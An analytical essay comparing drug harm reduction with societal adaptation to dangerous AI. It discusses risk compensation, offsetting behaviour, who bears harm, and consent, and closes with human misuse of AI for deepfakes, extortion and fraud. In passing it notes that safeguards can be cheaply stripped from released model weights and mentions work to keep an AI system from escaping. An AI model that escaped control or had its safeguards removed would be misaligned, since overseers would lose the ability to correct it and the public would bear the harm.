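# Where the comparison between drug harm reduction and societal adaptation to dangerous AI breaks down

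## Drug harm reduction, AI adaptation and the comparison between them

Harm reduction is policy that lowers the damage from a risky activity without requiring people to stop it. The term comes mainly from drug policy, where the best-known example is giving out clean syringes. Societal adaptation to artificial intelligence is a newer, similar idea, in which society changes so that a given AI capability, at a given level of availability, does less harm. Supporters of both assume that the dangerous thing will be around whether or not people want it. Critics of both object that people behave more recklessly when they are protected. Drug researchers have tested that objection for about three decades, and most of the evidence has gone against it. If the same holds for AI, that would seem to favor adaptation.

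### Clean syringes, naloxone and the charge of encouragement

Syringe programmes opened in Europe, and then in the United States, as HIV spread in the 1980s, according to Brookings (2024). HIV can spread through used needles but not through heroin itself, so a programme that supplies sterile syringes and collects used ones can reduce infections even if people keep injecting. Drug paraphernalia laws often made these programmes illegal in the United States, and the laws remain a problem. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Syringe Services Programs* (2026) reports that seven US cities had programmes at the end of 1991, and that there were 185 programmes nationwide in late 2007 and 587 in June 2026.

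Naloxone can reverse an overdose within minutes by blocking the receptors on which heroin, fentanyl and other opioids act. People who are overdosing can rarely give it to themselves, so take-home programmes supply it to friends, relatives and fellow users and train them to use it. *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a 2026 systematic review, cites a study that found a 14% reduction in overdose mortality in communities with active naloxone distribution.

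The rival approach tries to reduce drug use itself through criminal penalties and treatment aimed at abstinence, and it measures success by how many people take drugs. The two approaches lead to different judgments of methadone, a long-acting opioid that doctors prescribe in place of heroin. A patient who has held down a job for ten years on a daily dose is a success for harm reduction, because they no longer use dirty needles or street heroin. A government that wants abstinence considers the same patient still addicted, and British drug strategy since 2010 has leaned toward this view.

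Opponents say that harm reduction encourages drug use. Paul LePage, then governor of Maine, made this argument in April 2016 when he vetoed a bill to let pharmacists dispense naloxone without a prescription. He wrote that an addict with heroin in one hand and naloxone in the other gains "a sense of normalcy and security around heroin use" and so stays addicted. Route Fifty's *Naloxone Access Associated With Decline in Overdose Deaths* (2017) quotes the veto letter and adds that legislators overrode the veto nine days later.

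As a prediction, this could come true in several ways: more people might start, or those who already inject might do it more often, take bigger doses or put off treatment. Patients occasionally tell Sally Satel, a psychiatrist and drug policy scholar, that having naloxone to hand is a kind of insurance. *Expanding Naloxone Accessibility* (2025) quotes Satel's conclusion that "in some instances, it enhances risk taking". This is decent testimony that the effect exists in some people, but it doesn't show how many.

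Some objections to harm reduction are not predictions about its effects. In *Messages Underpinning Backlash to U.S. Harm Reduction Policy*, McKenna (2025) found 48 bills on syringe programmes or supervised drug-use centres in 19 US states from 2023 to 2025. Besides accusing such services of "enabling" drug use, opponents complained that they send mixed messages about whether it is legal and right. McKenna concedes that evidence cannot refute that complaint. Evidence also cannot settle whether someone who makes drug use safer becomes complicit in it, a question that *An ethical defense of safer supply* addresses. Only the prediction that these services enable drug use matters for the comparison with AI.

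Most of the evidence goes against the critics' prediction that harm reduction enables drug use. McKenna, whose employer, the R Street Institute, favours harm reduction, finds no support for it and points out that people who use the services are more likely to enter treatment and to stop using drugs (though they may have been readier to stop anyway). *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?* (2022), a systematic review, found no evidence that take-home naloxone raised opioid use or overdose. A later cohort study, summarised in Connections' *Publication highlight* (2023), found no increase in markers of risk after naloxone training, measured by how often people injected, how often they took benzodiazepines and how much of the time they used drugs alone. The best-known contrary result is in Doleac and Mukherjee's *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality,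 and Crime* (2022), which used the staggered dates of state naloxone laws as a natural experiment and found more opioid-related emergency room visits and more theft, with no measurable fall in deaths. Alexeev's *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* (2026) re-examined the data and found wrong dates for the laws and Google search figures that nobody can verify. In a corrected analysis, the rise in emergency room visits disappeared, leaving what Alexeev called "a very precise zero" in an interview for Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*. *Expanding Naloxone Accessibility* nonetheless describes the findings as mixed. A large effect looks unlikely, but a small one among some users remains possible.

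### How adaptation to AI works

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, contrast adaptation with measures that act on the AI systems themselves, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or releasing it only in stages. These are forms of restriction, which here means any measure that limits which AI capabilities companies build or who can get them. Bernardi and colleagues do not want to drop restriction, but they expect it to weaken. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Small teams can also cheaply strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights, the numerical parameters that make it run. Restriction also blocks good uses, since a model that refuses to discuss virology can't help a medical student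 learn it.

Their framework follows harm through five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. The running example is spear phishing, e-mail fraud that targets particular people. A company develops a general-purpose model that can write convincing messages. The model diffuses, meaning that it becomes available to various users, including a criminal. Use is when the criminal has the model write spear-phishing e-mails to the staff of, say, an arms manufacturer. The initial harm happens if somebody falls for one and the criminal gets access to sensitive files. Impact is whatever results from that. The criminal might sell the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

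Restriction acts before development or before diffusion. Adaptation acts further down, and Bernardi and colleagues sort it into avoidance, defence and remedy.

Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can make its staff's names and contact details difficult to find, and governments can build institutions that make punishment a credible threat. Defence tries to make the e-mails fail once they are sent. Staff learn to recognise phishing, software flags suspect messages, and only a few people can open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the harm after a break-in. The manufacturer can plant false documents among the real ones on its servers. The government can also make it less tempting for the firm's engineers to work for the foreign state, because stolen documents are often of little use without people who know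 the unwritten parts of the job.

The two drug measures fit this scheme, but they cover only defence and remedy. A sterile syringe is a defence because it prevents infection without preventing the injecting. Naloxone is a remedy because it is given after an overdose has begun. Avoidance has no real counterpart in harm reduction. Measures that make injecting more difficult or threaten users with punishment belong to the opposing approach to drug policy, which aims to reduce use. A good part of what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation would therefore count as enforcement in a debate about drugs.

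Their definition of adaptation also holds fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they spread. This is a sensible way to sort measures, but it leaves out any effect of adaptation on the spread itself. If a company published a model only because e-mail filters had improved, an estimate that assumed fixed availability would overstate how much harm the filters prevent, and nothing in the framework would show the error.

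### Risk compensation, moral hazard and crowding out

Several different things can go wrong when protection improves, and writers often run them together.

Risk compensation is taking more risk because an activity has become less likely to cause harm. In the stock example, a driver wearing a seat belt feels safer and drives faster, losing some of the belt's protection. Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, adds the example of children who play more roughly in protective gear. In such cases, the person who takes the extra risk is also among those it may hurt.

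Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else will bear the cost. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an owner who declines to install expensive fire protection because the building is insured. This is moral hazard even if the owner doesn't want a fire, because the insurer would pay for the damage. Lin points out that moral hazard requires two parties whose interests diverge, whereas a driver can take more risks because of a seat belt without a second party. The term has been imprecise from the start. Nineteenth-century insurers used it for arson, carelessness and bad character, and Jebari and colleagues quote an 1885 complaint that it was "rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception".

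Crowding out means taking fewer precautions because others are taking them. For example, tenants who used to check that the street door had shut behind them stop checking once the landlord hires a night guard. They have dropped a precaution, but they haven't taken up a dangerous activity or passed costs on to anyone else. If the guard does a worse job than they did, the building is less safe than before. Issues' *Solar Climate Intervention* describes the general pattern, in which a new and possibly cheap way to reduce a risk may weaken the incentive to take other steps against it. The worry there is that solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might displace cuts in emissions.

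Economists and policy writers often use "moral hazard" for all of these. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, think the label is often wrong. When the same person chooses to use a condom and then chooses to have riskier sex, "risk compensation" is the better name. By that test, most of the research on the "moral hazard" of naloxone is about risk compensation, because the user who takes a larger dose may die of it. But Wagner and Zizzamia allow that the situation is closer to the insurance case when a government supplies the protection, and the public does pay for many of the ambulances.

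Lin, a law professor, calls moral hazard pervasive and lists examples from health insurance, flood insurance and bank bailouts. Reynolds (2015), in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation*, judges the general evidence on moral hazard and risk compensation to be inconclusive. Their views on risk compensation, at least, are closer than this suggests, because Lin cites a review which found that people compensated for some safety measures and not for others. That finding suggests that risk compensation depends on conditions such as whether people notice the protection. Reynolds adds that cutting back on one precaution when another becomes available can leave people better off on balance.

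Adaptation can even increase people's efforts to reduce the underlying danger. Jebari and colleagues give the example of a sea wall, which might make people more relaxed about emissions because their town will stay dry, or might push them to cut emissions by reminding them every day that the sea is rising. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer can depend on what other policies accompany the wall.

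### From the comparison to an argument

*AI Security is Harm Reduction*, a 2026 post, compares AI security work to drug harm reduction. It opens with a drug corner in the Kensington district of Philadelphia in the early 1990s, where people were catching HIV from shared needles. Local activists from the AIDS group ACT UP handed out clean needles, and the authorities made arrests. After a legal battle, the city got an exemption that still stands. The post's author works on AI security but disapproves of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Friends and family find this puzzling. The author answers that the companies will do it with or without anyone's approval, and "if its going to happen anyway it might as well be secure".

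The post defends a choice of career, and it makes no forecast about how anyone will respond to better security. Some of the work it has in mind, such as using mathematical proof to keep an AI system from escaping, would change the system itself and so falls outside adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues define it. Still, the word "anyway" carries a lot of weight. It assumes that the dangerous activity will go on at the same rate whether or not somebody makes it safer, and that is exactly what critics of syringe programmes denied. If they were wrong about drugs, it is natural to think that the assumption is safe for AI as well. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

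1. Protecting people who use drugs did not much encourage drug use.
2. Adaptation to AI is protection of the same kind.
3. So adaptation will not much encourage dangerous conduct with AI.

Premise 1 is fairly well supported, and because it includes the word "much", a slight increase in risky use would not refute it. The finding that fits it least well concerns syringes, not naloxone. Analisa Packham's 2022 study in the *Journal of Public Economics* compared US counties that opened syringe programmes between 2008 and 2016 with counties that did not. HIV rates fell by 15% where programmes opened, but opioid-related deaths rose by 22%. McKenna has published a critical review of the study. Deaths are also an indirect measure of drug use, because the same amount of injecting kills more people once fentanyl enters the supply. The comparison accounts for this only if fentanyl reached both groups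 of counties alike. One such study does not overturn the rest of the evidence, but it is a reason to say "did not much encourage" rather than "did not encourage".

Premise 2 is much weaker. The drug studies mostly measure risk compensation among people who use drugs. They provide little evidence about moral hazard in the strict sense and less about crowding out, and adaptation to AI could lead to both. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account by one of Bernardi's group, includes insurance and compensation for victims among its remedies for phishing, and the term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. AI also differs from drugs in who bears the harm, in the presence of attackers and in the role of developers.

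A person who injects with a used needle bears much of the risk personally. Neither the arms manufacturer's staff nor the people killed by the copied weapon had any part in the phishing. This difference affects how cautious the risk-taker is to begin with. It also matters ethically, because part of the case for harm reduction is that it helps people who face a danger they chose.

A syringe exchange has no equivalent of an attacker, because HIV cannot plan a way around the programme and the clients do not want to be infected. A phisher does want the break-in, so better protection might discourage the attempt or might send the phisher to a company with worse filters. Studies of drug users who want to stay alive are a poor guide to which of these will happen.

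AI developers decide which capabilities exist and who can get them. Drugs have suppliers too, but heroin traffickers do not time their shipments according to how prepared health services are. An AI company can withhold a model, and its decision may depend partly on how well it thinks society would cope. Bernardi and colleagues see this as an advantage. They argue that without adaptation, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from openly released models is to restrict openness, and that adaptation offers a better chance of getting the benefits of open release with less of the harm. On their account, allowing wider release as protection improves would be part of the policy's purpose.

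## When protection leads someone to take more risk

A safer activity can attract more people and still do less harm overall. The result depends on two quantities:

total harm = number of risky acts × harm per act

Robert MacCoun, a psychologist who works on drug policy, set out the underlying framework in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998). His *Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction* (2012) splits the number of acts into the number of users and the amount each one takes, and sums the results across every type of harm. Policy can aim to reduce the number of users through prevention campaigns, the amount each takes through controlled-drinking programmes, or the harm per dose through clean syringes. But changing one factor can change the others. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) lists three ways a less harmful drug could end up with more users: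 more people start, fewer quit, and more of those who quit relapse. Existing users may also take more.

If protection halves the harm per act, total harm falls unless people at least double the number of acts. If protection removes only a tenth of the harm, about 11% more acts will cancel the benefit, and if it removes nine tenths, it would take ten times as many acts. In general, if protection removes a fraction p of the harm per act, total harm falls as long as the number of acts grows by a fraction smaller than p/(1−p).

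The offset is the share of the expected benefit that is lost because people change their behaviour. If harm per act halves and people respond with 20% more acts, total harm falls by 40% instead of 50%. A fifth of the expected benefit is lost, so the offset is 20%. At 100%, total harm is unchanged, and above 100% it is higher than it was before the protection.

Most protection reduces only one type of harm, but each extra risky act can cause the others too. Suppose infection accounts for a quarter of the harm from an average injection, and a sterile syringe prevents every infection. If people then injected a third more often, total harm would return to its original level, and the added harm would come from overdoses rather than infections. Packham's county figures, which show less HIV and more opioid deaths, fit this pattern, though other explanations fit them too.

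Harm per act is also an average over acts that differ greatly in how much harm they do. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, contrast a pregnant woman who relapses and injects heroin with an HIV-contaminated needle and an employed adult who uses marijuana at home on a Friday night. They also note that US emergency-room cases involving cocaine rose dramatically while the number of users fell. Fewer than 4% of people who had used cocaine in the past year reported seeking emergency help for drug use, so a small group of heavy users could push up the harm even as casual users quit. It therefore matters who adds the extra acts when protection improves, since many cautious newcomers may do less damage than a few reckless regulars.

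### Peltzman and the safer car

The best-known argument for a large offset is about cars. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) trace the idea to Lave and Weber in 1970 and credit the economist Sam Peltzman with its first rigorous application, in 1975. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government had made several safety features compulsory. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman reasoned that drivers trade safety against other things they want. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) summarises his argument as saying that drivers have a "demand for risk", which depends partly on their wish to earn more and partly on how much they expect to lose in a crash. By this reasoning, a seat belt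 reduces the expected loss, so drivers take more risks.

*Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers after car safety rules came in. It also found that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them, so total deaths did not fall.

Later research has not supported an offset of that size. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some change in how people drove, but the direct effect of the safety devices was far larger. The Institute of Medicine likewise concludes from the later literature that drivers speed more but fewer people die. A 1993 study it cites estimated that air bags reduced deaths by between 13.8% and 26.1%, even though more pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the cars died. This also counts against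 risk homeostasis, the most extreme version of the theory, which holds that people aim for a constant level of risk and so cancel out any gain in safety.

In racing, extra risk-taking comes closer to cancelling out the benefit of safer cars. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. This is plausible because racing drivers, unlike commuters, win by going faster, know their cars intimately, and have few reasons to slow down other than fear of a crash.

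### Four conditions for an offset

For a particular actor to "use up" the safety that a measure adds, as James Hedlund puts it in a review for injury researchers, four things have to be true:

1. The actor chooses how much risk to create.
2. The actor notices the protection.
3. The actor bears, or cares about, part of the harm that the protection removes.
4. The actor was holding back because of that harm.

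The actor has both a reason and a way to compensate only if all four of these are true. Some offset is then likely, but it may be tiny.

Choice is the simplest. A bus passenger who gets a seat belt cannot make the bus go faster.

The Institute of Medicine quotes the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, who found no measurable change in behaviour when a safety measure was largely invisible to users. Evans also reported no response to measures that affect only the outcome of a crash and not its probability. This second finding is harder to accept, because an air bag does nothing until the car has crashed, yet the air-bag study found more deaths outside the car, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful. The Formula One drivers responded *more* strongly to changes in their chance of surviving an accident. Perhaps racing drivers have a much better idea than most motorists of how well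 their car would protect them in a crash.

How much risk people take depends more on what they believe about a protection than on whether it works. Cawley and Dragone (2023), in *Harm Reduction*, note that sellers first marketed heroin as a safe, non-addictive alternative to morphine, and OxyContin as less addictive than older opioids. Anyone who used these drugs more often because of those claims did so without any reduction in the harm from each use.

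Protection can lead someone to take more risk even when the harm would fall on someone else. Winston and colleagues cite research suggesting that people pay less attention to infants in bath seats designed to prevent drowning, and take fewer precautions to keep children away from cigarette lighters with a safety device. The danger is to the child, but parents usually care about it as if it were their own. The *internalised share* is the fraction of the harm that a decision-maker bears, or acts as if they bore. When that share is zero, there is no risk compensation. A driver who cares nothing for pedestrians will not speed up when cars get softer bonnets, because that driver was never slowing down for pedestrians.

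The restraint in the fourth condition can be missing even when the stake is large. A driver stuck behind a lorry would suffer badly in a crash, but the lorry sets the speed, so an air bag wouldn't make the driver go faster. The same is true of a driver who keeps to the limit only because of speed cameras. Restraint also varies from person to person. The Institute of Medicine suggests that a safer car might make young drivers speed a good deal more but hardly affect older ones.

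### A worked example

The four conditions help show whether an offset is possible, but not how large it will be. An invented example shows what its size depends on.

A skier chooses an amount c of off-piste skiing. Each unit is worth 10 to the skier, so the total gain is 10c. Without protection the harm is 5c², which means that twice as much skiing does four times as much harm, perhaps because tired skiers make mistakes. An avalanche airbag prevents a share r of the harm. The skier bears all the harm that remains, knows these numbers, and picks the c that makes the following as large as possible:

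10c − (1−r)·5c²

A little more skiing adds 10 per unit to the gain and 10(1−r)c per unit to the harm. The skier skis more until the two are equal, at c = 1/(1−r). With no airbag, c is 1 and the harm is 5. With an airbag that prevents half the harm, c is 2 and the harm is 10. If the amount of skiing had stayed the same, harm would have fallen to 2.5, so the offset is 300%. In terms of the identity, the amount of skiing has doubled and the harm per unit of skiing has returned to its pre-airbag level of 5.

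Now suppose that the pleasure wears off. The gain is 10c − 5c², so each run adds less pleasure than the last, and beyond c = 1 more skiing reduces the gain. The best choice becomes c = 1/(2−r). When r goes from 0 to 0.5, skiing rises by a third, from 0.5 to 0.67, while harm per unit of skiing falls by a third. Total harm still drops, from 1.25 to 1.11, but it would have dropped to 0.625 if the skier had not changed, so the extra skiing cancels about 78% of the airbag's benefit.

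| Gain from skiing | Share of harm prevented (r) | Skiing chosen (c) | Harm | Harm if c had not changed | Net gain to the skier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10c | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10c | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10c | 0.9 | 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 10c − 5c² | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 10c − 5c² | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.625 | 3.33 |
| 10c − 5c² | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.125 | 4.55 |

The two cases differ in what limits the amount of skiing. If every run is as good as the last, danger is the only limit, so each improvement in the airbag leads to more skiing and more harm. If the pleasure wears off, boredom also limits the skiing. Even a perfect airbag would then not push c above 1, and harm would fall to zero. The effect of protection on a real activity therefore depends on what would still limit the activity if the danger went away, such as money, time, the law, or having had enough.

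The first skier is better off despite the extra harm. With the airbag, they could have stayed at c = 1 for a net gain of 7.5, but they chose to ski more and gained 10. If someone bears all the harm and judges it correctly, even an offset of 300% is no reason to withhold the protection. That conclusion fails if the person choosing c passes the harm on to others, as an AI developer might.

### Why drug users may respond little

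People who collect sterile syringes know the syringes protect them and have an obvious stake in not catching HIV. It is less clear that they have much choice about how often they inject, or that fear of infection was restraining them. Someone who injects several times a day to avoid withdrawal is probably not basing the number of injections on the chance of infection. If fear of HIV was not limiting their use, reducing that fear with a clean syringe would not lead them to inject more. This matters for total consumption because a minority of users consume most of the quantity of nearly every drug except tobacco (MacCoun and Martin, 2008, *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*), so much of the consumption comes from the people least able to change their use in response to protection.

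Dependence does not have this effect on people who have never used the drug, who use it now and then, or who have managed to stop. They still have a choice, and the Institute of Medicine's three routes to more users largely involve these groups. Because the drug is addictive, a small increase in the number who start can mean many extra years of use, which a short study would miss.

The protection also leaves users exposed to much of the danger. A sterile syringe doesn't prevent overdose, arrest or addiction, and naloxone usually works only if someone else is there to give it. A measure that removes a small part of the total harm gives people only a small reason to do more of the risky activity. If the airbag prevented a tenth of the harm, even the skier who never gets bored would ski only 11% more.

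These are good reasons to expect a small offset among people who use drugs, and they fit the studies that found little or none. But we cannot tell from them how much of that result comes from dependence and how much from the danger that remains. A study can also find no risk compensation because the protection never took effect. The Institute of Medicine describes a programme that made condoms available in Seattle schools. Students took a relatively large number, but neither sexual activity nor condom use increased. If the students were no safer than before, they had no added safety that might lead them to take more risk.

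### When a safer substitute backfires

Economists are often less willing to treat addicts as insensitive to risk. Cawley and Dragone build on the theory of rational addiction, in which people look ahead and weigh the pleasure of a drug against everything it will cost them. In their model, long-run use of an addictive good is

c = α(u − p − π)

where u is the enjoyment from first use, p is the price in money, π is the future loss from addiction and ill health, and α is a positive number. If u is no greater than p + π, the person does not use the drug in the long run. By this reasoning a syringe programme should raise use somewhat, because it lowers π. The equation alone does not show whether the rise would be noticeable.

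Cawley and Dragone, however, set out to study safer substitutes rather than syringes. Examples include e-cigarettes for smokers, and the prescription opioids methadone and buprenorphine for people addicted to heroin or painkillers. Such products can backfire even if no one becomes less afraid. In their model, past use builds up an addictive stock, which fades with time and makes the next dose more desirable. The substitute adds to the same stock as the original. A smoker who takes up vaping has less need of a cigarette now, but vaping also sustains the craving that cigarettes satisfy.

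Whether vaping improves a smoker's health depends on how addictive it is and how closely it replaces cigarettes. If it is mildly addictive, the smoker smokes less and ends up healthier. If it is moderately addictive, the smoker still smokes less but ends up less healthy, because the harm from vaping and the added addiction outweighs the benefit of fewer cigarettes. If it is highly addictive, the smoker vapes and smokes more than before. Someone who has never smoked is worse off in every case if they start vaping, because it replaces no cigarettes, and a highly addictive product can also lead them to smoke.

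These results are less informative than they look, because the labels are partly circular. Cawley and Dragone call a substitute "highly addictive" when its addictiveness passes the threshold at which use of the original good rises. They acknowledge that addictiveness and the other key quantities are hard to measure. Some indirect evidence suggests that vaping is not highly addictive in this sense, since people smoke more when vaping becomes more expensive. If it is only mildly addictive, taxing it would damage health.

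In Cawley and Dragone's model, use of both products can rise at first even when the person eventually gives up the original, so an early evaluation can make a successful drug programme look like a failure. When they add the burden of resisting temptation to the model, the substitute backfires in fewer cases.

The model is less useful for naloxone. In it, people who use opioids might take naloxone to make opioids less rewarding and help themselves quit, while people who don't use opioids have no reason to take it. But friends keep take-home naloxone on hand in case someone overdoses. Critics worry that having it available leads people to take more risks, and this part of the model does not address that.

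Most adaptation to AI has no equivalent of the addictive stock. A phishing filter, for example, is not pleasurable and does not create a craving for phishing. Cawley and Dragone's cases of harm reduction backfiring or succeeding are therefore a poor basis for arguing against or for adaptation.

### What the drug evidence cannot measure

An AI company differs from the people in the drug studies on each of the four conditions, and not always in the same direction. It can postpone a release, which is more control than many dependent users have over their next dose, and it can employ people to track how well society's defences are working. Both make it more likely that the company will take more risk when protection improves. But most of the harm from its product may fall on strangers, and if the company gives that harm no weight, better protection for them will not change its plans. A government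 deciding how tightly to regulate AI has other concerns, including budgets and elections. Counts of injections and overdoses cannot show how large any of these responses would be.

Drug policymakers also have many chances to discover a mistake. Overdoses are frequent, and each one kills at most one person. If a programme led people to take much more risk, researchers could look for the effect by comparing places with and without the programme, and a city could change its policy. Users may learn too. MacCoun and Martin report the historian David Musto's argument that drug epidemics die down partly because new generations see what the drug did to older users. Building on this, Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues have argued that treatment may achieve less early in an epidemic because it interferes with that learning. MacCoun and Martin call this work fairly speculative because long-term data are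 lacking.

Some AI harms, like overdoses, are common enough for people to notice whether protection has led to more risk-taking. Phishing attacks are frequent and most do limited damage, so a firm whose staff grew careless after it installed a better filter would have a fair chance of finding out. The same effect would be much harder to detect with rare catastrophes. Suppose that better defences encouraged developers to take risks that doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 4%. The chance of getting through ten years without one would fall from about 82% to about 66%. A decade without a disaster would be the more likely outcome either way, so it would be weak evidence about whether the defences had made developers reckless. If the risk came from a model whose weights anyone could download, nobody could withdraw the model after a disaster revealed the problem.

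## Who bears the harm and who agreed to it

Drug users choose a risk that falls largely on themselves, while victims of AI misuse do not choose the risk they face. This contrast is easy to overstate, because drugs also harm people who do not use them, and many users have limited control over their use.

### How much of the harm falls on drug users

*Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) is the best-known attempt to separate the harm drugs do to users from the harm they do to others. Members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs and two invited specialists met for a day and scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine covered harm to the user, such as death, dependence and lost relationships, and seven covered harm to other people, such as injury, crime and family breakdown.

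The group first scores the drugs on each criterion, giving 100 to the most harmful and scoring the others in proportion, so a drug with 50 does half as much harm. It then weights each criterion by how much the gap between 0 and 100 matters, because a score of 100 for environmental damage may matter much less than a score of 100 for overdose deaths. The weighted scores add up to a total out of 100, which makes it possible to compare harm to users with harm to others.

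Two later panels used the same method. Broman and colleagues (2025) brought together 17 US experts, and Crépault, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Drug harms in Canada*, reported the scores of a panel of 20. The British and Canadian results show how much the split can vary:

| Drug and study | Harm to users | Harm to others | Share falling on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin, UK | 34 | 21 | 38% |
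| Crack cocaine, UK | 37 | 17 | 31% |
| Alcohol, UK | 26 | 46 | 64% |
| Alcohol, Canada | 52.4 | 26.4 | 34% |

The twofold difference between the British and Canadian results on alcohol's harm to others probably reflects how harm was scored, not how drinkers behave. The Canadian panel took the number of users into account on every criterion. The British study did not do so for harm to users, and critics complained that it had mixed harm to individuals with harm to the population. The choice of criteria also affects the results. The US panel added withdrawal and legal consequences, both of which count as harm to the user, and then rated every drug except cannabis as more harmful to users than to others. The Canadian panel did the same for every drug except cocaine and methamphetamine. Cocaine scored highest of all the drugs for organised crime and for damage abroad.

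Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, call such rankings fundamentally flawed because they combine harms that are not comparable into one number. Broman and colleagues accept that the weights are purely a matter of judgement. The overall scores in the US and British studies correlate at 0.87, but the studies are not fully independent, since Lawrence Phillips co-wrote the British one and ran both of the later meetings. The percentages in the table are therefore rough. Still, all three panels judged that heroin, or the illicit opioids that have largely replaced it in Canada, did more harm to users than to others, though the harm to others was never trivial.

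### Dependence and consent

People who inject drugs may have much less choice about continuing than they had about starting. Philosophers have debated this mainly over heroin prescription, which requires the patient's consent. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, by the philosopher Arthur Krieger, describes both sides. Louis Charland holds that addiction is compulsive and replaces a person's stable values with an inflated concern for the drug, so they cannot weigh the risks of being prescribed it. Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu reply that cravings are ordinary appetites, which addicted people can resist when they have reason to.

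Krieger thinks both sides get addiction wrong. People who inject xylazine, a veterinary sedative that can cause severe wounds, still care about their limbs and seek treatment to keep them. But they control their drug use less reliably than people control an ordinary appetite. Krieger argues that addiction weakens the ability to choose whether to use a drug much more than the ability to choose between two sources of it, unless one source is available sooner. A doctor can therefore get valid consent to prescribe heroin, provided the patient is neither badly intoxicated nor in severe withdrawal at the time.

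The same distinction applies to syringes. A man who cannot reliably stop injecting can still prefer a clean needle to a dirty one, so his consent to the protection is valid even if his consent to the danger is not. Many users also don't know what danger they are accepting. Crépault and colleagues describe the opioids on Canada's illegal market as a changing mixture of fentanyls, other synthetic opioids, benzodiazepines and veterinary tranquillisers, and buyers can hardly agree to the risk of a substance they don't know is there.

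Dependence may keep drug users from taking much more risk when they are better protected. But if some do take more, their dependence also makes it harder to say they chose the extra risk freely.

### The harm that harm reduction leaves out

Some critics think harm reduction looks good only because its supporters ignore harm to people who don't use drugs. Nicholas King, a bioethicist, argues this in *Harm Reduction: A Misnomer* (2020), though he is not hostile to the programmes. He accepts that supervised injection sites prevent deaths and that the feared increases in drug use and discarded needles did not happen. But he points out that nobody adds up the other harms. Nearby homes and shops may lose value, and families and carers go on living with someone else's addiction. King also counts the mixed message that opponents complain of as a harm, even though it is hard to measure.

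King considers several reasons why these harms go uncounted. They might be impossible or merely difficult to quantify, or advocates might count them but give them almost no weight. He thinks advocates most likely dismiss these harms because they reject the moral views behind them. In his account, compassion for people who are badly off was always the real motive for harm reduction, and the talk of reducing total harm came later.

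King's argument that keeping users alive supports drug dealers by preserving their customers is weak. By that reasoning, a surgeon who saves a smoker's life supports the tobacco industry, and few people would count that as a harm of the surgery. The complaint about neighbours and families is better, because a study that measures only overdoses and infections among users cannot establish that a programme reduces harm overall. Still, the evidence on the harms that researchers have managed to measure mostly favours the programmes.

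King's account of the motive also suggests a difference from AI. A syringe programme helps people who are badly off and who carry out the risky activity themselves. With AI misuse, the people who are badly off are usually not the ones misusing the AI, and society has no comparable reason to be gentle with those who cause the harm.

### Victims of AI misuse

In February 2026, UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that people had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes within a year. These are realistic fake images or videos that show a real person naked or in a sexual act. In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The targets included healthcare providers and emergency services, whose files contain information about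 people who may never have used AI.

Figures for fraud are less specific to AI. The FBI's annual report on internet crime, published in April 2025, recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024. People over 60 lost nearly $5 billion of that, more than any other age group. The total includes internet crime with and without AI, so it shows who is exposed to online fraud but not how much AI has added to the losses.

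The offenders in these cases bear almost none of the direct harm. They may go to prison, but that is a legal punishment, and their victims are the ones who suffer the humiliation or lose their savings. Other people bear perhaps a third of the harm from heroin, but nearly all of the harm from a sexual deepfake. Drugs and AI therefore differ in degree in who bears the harm, though the difference is large. Drug users also consent to varying degrees, but the child in a deepfake did not consent at all.

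The contrast makes adaptation easier to defend than harm reduction in two respects. The first is complicity. Krieger argues that a needle exchange supplies a key ingredient of whatever the injection leads to, much as someone who sells a murderer a gun is involved even if the murderer could have found another weapon. Krieger concludes that the programme is acceptable only if the drug use it supports is not immoral. This objection doesn't apply to a bank that blocks suspicious transfers, because the bank supplies nothing that the fraudster uses.

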